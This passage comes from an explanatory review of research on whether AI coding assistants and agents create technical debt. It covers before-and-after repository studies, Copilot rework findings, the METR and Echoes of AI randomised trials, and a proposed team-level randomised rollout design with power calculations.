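As before, αᵢ is a constant for each repository. β₁ is the trend before adoption, β₂ is the jump at adoption and β₃ is the trend afterwards. With no controls, the forecast of what would have happened without adoption depends on the project's earlier trend and an adjustment for its age.

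That is risky for young projects, whose growth rarely follows a straight line. Suppose a project makes 2, 4, 6 and 8 bug fixes in its first four months and would then have levelled off at 8 a month. It adopts an agent in month 5, and the agent's mistakes require 2 extra fixes a month, so the total stays at 10. Ignoring the logarithms and the age term, the model extends the old trend to 10, 12 and 14 fixes in months 5 to 7. The estimates would therefore show no jump at adoption and then a relative decline, as if the agent had reduced the need for fixes. A similar project without an agent would have shown the levelling off.

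About 90% of the repositories in the full sample dated from 2025 or later, so this is a serious concern. Their average commits fell from 19.2 a month before adoption to 7.7 afterwards, which could mean that AI failed to sustain the work or that new projects often start with a burst of activity. Quality followed broadly similar patterns in an older group of 114 projects, which averaged 3.5 years of age, but that group had no controls either.

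The quality measures were also sparse. Projects averaged 0.2 issues with a bug label before adoption and 0.1 afterwards, so a change would be hard to detect. Automated checks failed about as often as before (29.1% and 27.4% of the time). The share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9%, which Fang and colleagues attribute mainly to the fall in other commits. The average time to resolve an issue rose from 10.5 to 29.4 days. This could be because the code had become harder to change or because maintainers had lost interest.

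The study may help explain why the gains in the Cursor study faded. The share of commits containing saved AI conversations fell from 32.8% in the first month after adoption to 16.1% by six months and 4.4% by twelve. This decline is consistent with many developers gradually giving up the tools, though some may only have stopped saving their conversations.

### Who does the extra maintenance?

Feiyang Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the human effort spent on maintenance in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. After GitHub Copilot was introduced, output in open-source projects rose mainly among less experienced contributors, and the code needed more rework. Core developers, the experienced people who look after a project, reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own.

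Extra review and rework are closer to the interest on technical debt than a count of warnings is, because they take people's time. They also show how a project's total output can rise while the people who know it best get less done. But the extra review alone doesn't show that the code got worse, because if occasional contributors submit more changes, there is more to review even when the quality is the same. Rework is stronger evidence of worse code, although developers may also revise code more often when AI makes revision easier.

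The early Copilot mostly completed code as people typed, so the size of the effect may not apply to agents. The direction of the effect is consistent with the company study, where pull requests per reviewer doubled. The paper has also circulated with "may decrease" instead of "decreases" in its title, and the weaker wording suits observational evidence better.

### Randomised trials

Random assignment removes the selection bias that threatens all these comparisons. The best-known trial is from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on real issues in large open-source projects they knew, and randomly decided for each issue whether they could use AI. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, the developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed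 it had made them 20% faster.

Most of the developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR later began a follow-up but announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design. The newer data suggested a speedup, but the estimate was unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks for that reason.

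Neither experiment could measure delayed harm from AI use. When researchers randomise individual issues, code written with and without AI ends up in the same project, so any later slowdown affects both kinds of task. To measure the effect on later maintenance, researchers need to keep the two kinds of code apart.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment. Developers first added a feature to a Java web application of about 2,500 lines, some with AI assistants and some without. Different developers then received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. Of the 151 people who finished either task, 95% were professional developers.

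| Second task | Code written with AI (40 people) | Code written without AI (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for code written with AI, so a 22% slowdown is consistent with the data. The researchers had hoped for 128 people in the second phase but got 75. With that sample, they had an 80% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 17% chance of detecting a small one, so the trial could easily miss a modest slowdown like one that a 10% rise in complexity might cause.

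Assignment was random in the second phase, but in the first, developers chose whether to use AI. The AI group included more Java beginners, which would probably make its code harder to extend. The trial's comparison therefore reflects differences between the developers as well as their use of AI, although a second analysis that adjusted for Java skill also found no significant difference in time.

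Only a third of the people assigned to the second task submitted a working solution. This low completion rate could hide a harmful effect if bad code made people give up, but similar numbers finished in each group.

Developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex method worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% in the other group. But the other group introduced more new complex methods (0.37 per person, compared with 0.15), and the two groups' overall scores were almost equal.

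The trial covered one small feature, so debt had little time to accumulate, and the participants used assistants from late 2024, before agents were common. It is still valuable because it measured how long the next change took, which warnings and complexity only approximate.

### How a company could randomise the rollout

Borg and colleagues describe three experiments by Cui and colleagues that randomised access to GitHub Copilot among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Over two to eight months, developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. The only measure of quality was how often the software built successfully. That rate was lower with Copilot at Accenture, but did not differ when the researchers pooled the companies.

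A test of delayed costs would need to last longer and randomise teams rather than individuals, because teammates work on the same code even if only some of them have the agent. The company could pair teams with similar languages, codebase sizes and past growth in complexity, then randomly choose which team in each pair gets the agent now and which waits a year. Parallel trends would then hold on average by design, because no team would choose its own date.

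Rolling the agent out in many small steps is easier to manage but makes the long-run estimate less precise. With 80 teams in two waves, the company could compare 40 teams that have used the agent for a year with 40 that are still waiting. With four waves starting at months 0, 4, 8 and 12, only 20 teams would have a year of use when the last 20 start, so the standard error of the one-year estimate would be about 40% larger than with two waves.

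Even 80 teams might be too few. With n teams in each group, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × s × √(2/n),

where s is the standard deviation of the outcome across teams. Suppose s is 0.3 for the change in log complexity over a year. Two groups of 40 could then detect a rise of about 21%, while detecting a rise of 10% would take about 155 teams in each group. Few companies are that large, so several might have to run the same trial together.

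Teams assigned to wait would probably use some AI anyway. The company should still compare all teams by their original assignment (an intent-to-treat estimate), because dropping teams that ignored it would bring back self-selection. If 90% of early teams and 30% of late teams used the agent, and code complexity ended up 6% higher in the early group, the effect of use would be about 6%/(0.9 − 0.3) = 10%, assuming that assignment affected the code only through use of the agent. If withholding agents for a year is unrealistic, the company could give them to everyone and randomise a rule instead, such as whether a person must review every change an agent writes.

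Each month, the company would record warnings, complexity and codebase size separately. After a year, it could adapt the second phase of Borg and colleagues' trial by giving developers from other teams comparable tasks in each codebase, without telling them which teams had the agent. The time they took and the tests they broke would directly measure how much technical debt hinders later work.

| Design | What identifies the effect | Horizon | Quality outcome | Result |
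|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records (Demirer and colleagues) | Similar developers one year earlier | 30 weeks | App ratings and downloads | Commits +180%, releases +30%, no rise in use of new apps |
| Company records (He and colleagues) | Different adoption dates within one company | Up to about a year after adoption | Reverts, follow-up fixes | Pull requests doubled, reverted share did not rise, human review fell |
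| Before-and-after trends (Fang and colleagues) | Each project's own earlier trend | Varies by project | Bug fixes, tests, automated checks | No broad decline, but slower resolution of issues |
| Maintenance work (Feiyang Xu and colleagues) | Change after Copilot's introduction | Period after the introduction | Rework, load on core developers | More rework, core developers wrote 19% less code |
| Randomised issues (METR) | Random permission to use AI | One task | None for later maintenance | 19% slower with early-2025 tools |
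| Randomised handover (Borg and colleagues) | Random assignment of code to new developers | One later task | Time, CodeHealth, test coverage | No significant difference, small effects not ruled out |
| Randomised access (Cui and colleagues) | Random access to Copilot | 2 to 8 months | Successful builds | 26% more tasks, no pooled difference in builds |
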